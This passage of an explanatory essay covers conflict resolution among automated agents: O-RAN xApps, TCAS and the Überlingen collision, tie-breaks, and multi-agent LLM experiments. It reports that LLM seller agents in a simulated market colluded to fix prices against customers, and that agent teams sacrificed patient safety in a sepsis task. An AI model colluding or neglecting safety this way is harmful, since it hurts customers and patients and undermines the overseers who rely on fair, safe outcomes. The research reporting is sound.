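Janz and colleagues think it often matters more whether a conflict is visible in the agents' instructions or appears only in operation. In their example, an operator increases the capacity of one slice, a share of the network set aside for a particular service. The radio controller takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, and a third program immediately admits more users. The controller for the cables behind the antennas needs seconds to minutes to adjust. Until the cable controller finishes, people on the neighbouring slice get poor service.

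Checking the instructions would reveal no problem in this case, because none of them contradicts another. Janz and colleagues recommend setting limits on what any agent may do, then deciding jointly within those limits and testing the decision in a simulation of the network. If the simulation misses a problem, the system should return to its last working configuration and alert an operator. The method works only if the simulation is accurate and fast enough for the decision at hand.

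### From self-organising networks to O-RAN

Mobile operators have long experience with such conflicts. Self-organising networks adjust their own radio settings, and several functions may try to change the same setting. According to Janz and colleagues, the mobile industry's standards have covered how to coordinate these functions since 3GPP Release 10.

The issue has returned with O-RAN, a set of specifications that lets operators combine equipment and software from different companies. Small control programs called xApps run side by side on one platform and adjust the radio network. Their developers may never have tested them together.

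Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, set up such a clash on a real radio network with three phones. The network had two slices, A for priority customers and B for everyone else. Every ten seconds, two xApps each set the slices' shares of the radio capacity. One always gave each slice half. The other favoured slice A if it had more phones:

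share for A = (phones in A / all phones + 1 / number of slices) / 2

With one phone in each slice, both xApps gave slice A a share of 1/2. After a minute, a third phone joined slice A. The second xApp's formula now gave A (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 = 7/12, while the first still gave it 1/2, so they kept overwriting each other's setting. In one run, the download speed of the phone in slice B swung by more than a factor of two. B's share was only switching between 5/12 and 1/2, which is a fifth larger, so the constant switching may itself have disturbed the connections.

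The remedy was a fixed priority rule. Software on the platform checked every command and, when both xApps addressed the same slice, rejected the equal-split xApp's command. Over ten runs with the rule and ten without it, the average variation in download speed (its standard deviation) fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits a second, and average speed did not drop.

The rule ended the conflict by dropping one of the two goals. Since the equal-split xApp did nothing else, switching it off would have worked as well in this test. A priority rule helps more when two programs overlap only occasionally and both do useful work the rest of the time.

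Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, studied xApps that work at different levels. One divided a cell's capacity among three slices, starting from 34%, 33% and 33%, and could raise a slice's share by at most five percentage points. The other guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the whole cell's capacity. Each guarantee exceeded its slice's share, and the three totaled 120%.

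In 17 minutes, the detection software logged 147 guarantees above a slice's share, 49 cases in which the guarantees exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 cases in which a slice's share changed back and forth. The first two counts are a poor measure of how common such conflicts are, because the conflict was built into the settings and the software skipped repeats within 20 seconds. Simple arithmetic would have revealed both problems before the xApps started. Sinha and colleagues did not test a remedy.

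### How aircraft choose opposite directions

Two aircraft on a collision course have less than a minute to coordinate their maneuvers. Many airliners carry TCAS, a unit that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the pilots 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, then tells them to climb or descend when 35 seconds remain, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

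The TCAS unit projects a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It then picks the one that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units must also avoid choosing the same direction.

Before choosing a direction, each unit checks whether the other has already announced one. If so, it normally takes the opposite direction. Usually one unit detects the danger slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the unit with the higher radio address, which is unique to each aircraft, reverses its choice.

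The addresses also determine which unit can change its instruction later. If the aircraft move unexpectedly, the unit with the lower address can reverse its instruction once, and the other unit has to follow. This keeps the two from revising their choices forever, as the one-way notices do in CoAgent.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, as BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, records. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and both had working TCAS units, which chose opposite directions as intended. FAA gives this sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

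| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both units sound a first alert |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The air traffic controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the air traffic controller is busy at another screen |
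| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. Each crew did what its airline had taught. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important safeguard, while the Boeing's operator told pilots to obey TCAS even if an air traffic controller instructed otherwise.

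Everyone therefore had to follow the same priority rule. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had put air traffic control first, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it, though the instruction came too late to guarantee the required distance between them. Other failures contributed. One person was covering two screens that night, and maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone line.

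A near miss over Japan 17 months earlier had been a warning. One airliner followed air traffic control and the other followed TCAS, and both descended. A sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

Training objectives from 1997 already told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with air traffic control, according to a letter that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sent in August 2002, the month after the collision. But the German investigators found that the published rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. From November 2003, an amendment required airlines to include TCAS procedures and training in their operations manuals (ICAO, 2003). By 2007, Europe's air traffic organisation could quote a clear rule that pilots must follow TCAS even if air traffic control says otherwise (EUROCONTROL,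 2007).

The rules also restrict the lower-ranking side. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the air traffic controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that it is over. A fleet that ranks its agents needs the same rule, because an agent that has not been told it was overruled may keep repeating its instruction.

Since people may still disobey, engineers also changed the software. A version published in 2008 is better at detecting when one aircraft moves against its instruction, and can then reverse the other aircraft's instruction.

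### Ties between identical agents

Two copies of a model can get stuck in the same way as two TCAS units that both choose to climb. Suppose both claim task 1, and each is instructed to switch tasks if another agent has claimed the same one. Both switch to task 2, see that they have collided again, and switch back.

If two agents always see the same information and respond in the same way, no rule based on that information alone can make them choose different tasks. They need something that differs between them, such as random choices or unique numbers. If each agent picks at random between two tasks, they have an even chance of choosing different ones in each round, and about 3% of pairs would still be choosing the same task after five rounds. If each agent has a unique number and the one with the lower number keeps its task while the other switches, they separate in one round.

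LLM agents do not always respond identically, but their responses can be similar enough to cause collisions, as when 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. If the agents were numbered, the lowest-numbered of the 18 could keep the name and each of the others could add its own number to it. Telling the other 17 to pick new names might only cause another collision.

This kind of tie-break works only if the numbers come from a system that the agents do not control, since an agent that could choose its own number would pick one that wins. Always favouring low numbers hardly matters for aircraft, which rarely tie, but agents that compete many times a day would need a rotating order. The numbers are also unrelated to which agent's goal is better. In the experiment with three programming languages, a tie-break could have ended the conflict early, but it would have picked the language arbitrarily.

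### Up to 80 agents building a game

Some developers give agents job titles or a boss in the hope that they will organise themselves. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based, open-world fantasy game for the browser. The agents worked for 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, and shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five models and three sets of instructions. It told some groups only to form teams, specified teams such as programming or play testing for others, and in the rest made one agent chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it.

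The instructions made little difference. Every version produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace unsuited to human players. But the models differed greatly in how they worked together.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents edited the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
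| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents kept almost entirely to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both groups completed few of them. Agents often abandoned changes that conflicted.

Anthropic measured sharing by how much of an agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had contributed more to. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means that the agent shared no files.

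Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had in effect adopted ownership without anyone telling them to. Ownership prevents most merge conflicts, but it did not lead to a better game here. The parts of a game have to work together, and a high merge rate does not show that they do.

Keeping agents apart works better when their tasks are separate. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, using a forum to coordinate. The agents chose their own targets, and some specialised in certain types of flaw. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while independent agents with assigned sections of code found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and also searched code outside those sections. Within the assigned sections, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

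### A safety lead in a team of nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that one kind of assigned role can matter a great deal. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

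No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would be:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, but only about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. The other programming task was a news recommender that had to balance getting views with limiting misinformation.

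The researchers then tried changes to the team. In one, the manager made one of the eight programmers a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could edit any file. In another, before dividing the work, the manager wrote a safety document that set out what the whole program had to achieve. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, estimated across five models.

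| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the lead and the document together helped most reliably. The lead alone closed the gap on the sepsis task but hardly helped with the recommender. Group chat was erratic, adding 54 points on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview but taking away three with Opus 4.6. Neither having agents review each other's work nor making every programmer responsible for safety reliably helped.

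Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in teams tested the finished program less often. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault was outside their own assignment. Differences in testing the program and in finding and fixing faults accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, and the recommender result was not statistically clear.

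Those percentages describe a correlation, and a Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts. The evidence for the effects of the changes themselves is stronger, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random. A higher safety score also had a drawback, since catching more patients meant treating more people.

### Why one role helped and another did not

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In *Aligning AI Teams*, the ordinary team already had a manager that divided the work, much like the chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment, but that manager did not prevent the safety gap. The improvement came from adding an agent that was responsible for the whole result and could change anyone's work. Nothing in the published description of the game experiment suggests that its chief executive had a comparable duty to check and repair the finished game.

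The models' abilities also differed between the tasks. A single agent could already build a reasonably safe sepsis program, so the lead only had to bring out a skill the team already had. Anthropic concluded that its models had poor taste in games, and changing the chain of command does not give agents a skill they all lack.

Group size probably mattered too. A lead can read the work of seven other programmers, but a chief checking all 980 pull requests that a group of 80 opens in 12 hours would have 44 seconds for each. Paliskara and colleagues likewise found that a lead helped when agents had to set priorities for a budget but not when they placed orders before reading their messages.

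The studies also measured different things, and a lead can make a team more cautious without making it better at combining code. Anthropic could separate these explanations by making one agent in each game-building group responsible for playing the game regularly and allowing it to fix any file.

### Coordination against customers

Better coordination among agents can leave everyone else worse off. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. The experiment was based on Bertrand competition, an economic model in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, which should push prices down towards cost.

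When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

A public list can be enough because it lets sellers respond to any price cut. Suppose four sellers share 100 customers equally, and all charge 15 for an item that costs them 10. Each sells 25 items and earns 125 per round. If one seller cuts its price to 14, it sells all 100 items and earns 400 that round. If the others match the cut in the next round, each seller then earns only 100 per round. The first seller gains 275 once but loses 25 in every later round, so its gain is gone after 11 more rounds. A patient seller may therefore keep its price at 15.

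Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers in a fiercely competitive market also end up charging the same. How far above 10 the prices stayed would settle the question, but Anthropic did not publish this for the runs without a channel. All the sellers were Claude models, which probably made it easier for them to predict one another. But similarity does not always lead to cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, where agents could keep cooperating or betray one another, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

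Collusion could also undermine the use of prices to share resources within a fleet. In the example with 100 machine-hours, A and B could secretly agree to bid ten cents an hour for 50 hours each. The cluster's owner would lose most of its income, and the hours would no longer go to the most valuable jobs. A ban on private messages might not prevent this if the agents can see each other's bids.

### Fleets with several owners

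When agents belong to different companies, no company can decide alone who is in charge of them all. But the shared resource often has an owner who can set the rules. For example, the maintainers of a GitHub project decide which changes to accept, no matter who runs the agents that submit them. For telecommunications, Janz and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent work inside the part of the network whose management system already has authority over the equipment. They advise against letting an agent and an existing controller change the same equipment with equal authority, which they consider the hardest arrangement to coordinate.

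When a system has no single owner, the parties can agree on a common rule. Airlines from different countries use the same tie-break and order of precedence, and the Gao and Rexford conditions keep internet routes stable without a central authority. But such rules take time to establish, and the Überlingen collision showed the danger of only some parties following them.

Otherwise, the agents have to negotiate or trade. Negotiation lets each company keep its limits private and does not require a common currency. Janz and colleagues consider markets suitable when many agents compete for resources and no one is trusted to decide for all of them. They cite theoretical work by Lovén and colleagues, which found that a decentralised market can match the best central plan if the services depend on one another in a simple, tree-like pattern. If the dependencies are more complex, prices may never settle.

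Three agents and three machines are enough to show this. Each agent needs two machines at once, and a single machine is useless to it:

| Agent | Machines it needs | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | $3 |
| B | 2 and 3 | $3 |
| C | 3 and 1 | $3 |

Only one agent can get its pair. If A gets it, nobody uses machine 3, so competition should push that machine's price to zero. Machine 2 must then cost at least $3, or B would want to buy its pair as well. Machine 1 must also cost at least $3, or C would. But A would then have to pay at least $6 for a pair worth $3. The same happens if B or C gets its pair, so no set of prices works.

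Janz and colleagues suggest putting such a group of interdependent resources under one manager, who offers outsiders a simple combined product. Here, the manager could auction complete pairs. All three agents would bid up to $3, so the manager would still need a way to break the tie, but the auction would end. The companies would have to trust the manager, which can be as hard as agreeing on a coordinator.

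The favourable results for markets also cover only a single round of trading. Agents that trade every day can learn to manipulate later rounds, as can the market operator. Janz and colleagues cite another theoretical paper, which found that monitoring does not deter cheating and recommends removing the incentive, for example through binding commitments or competition between market operators. The draft also requires agents to prove their identity to one another and to hold a record of every decision that changes the network, so that people can check it afterwards.
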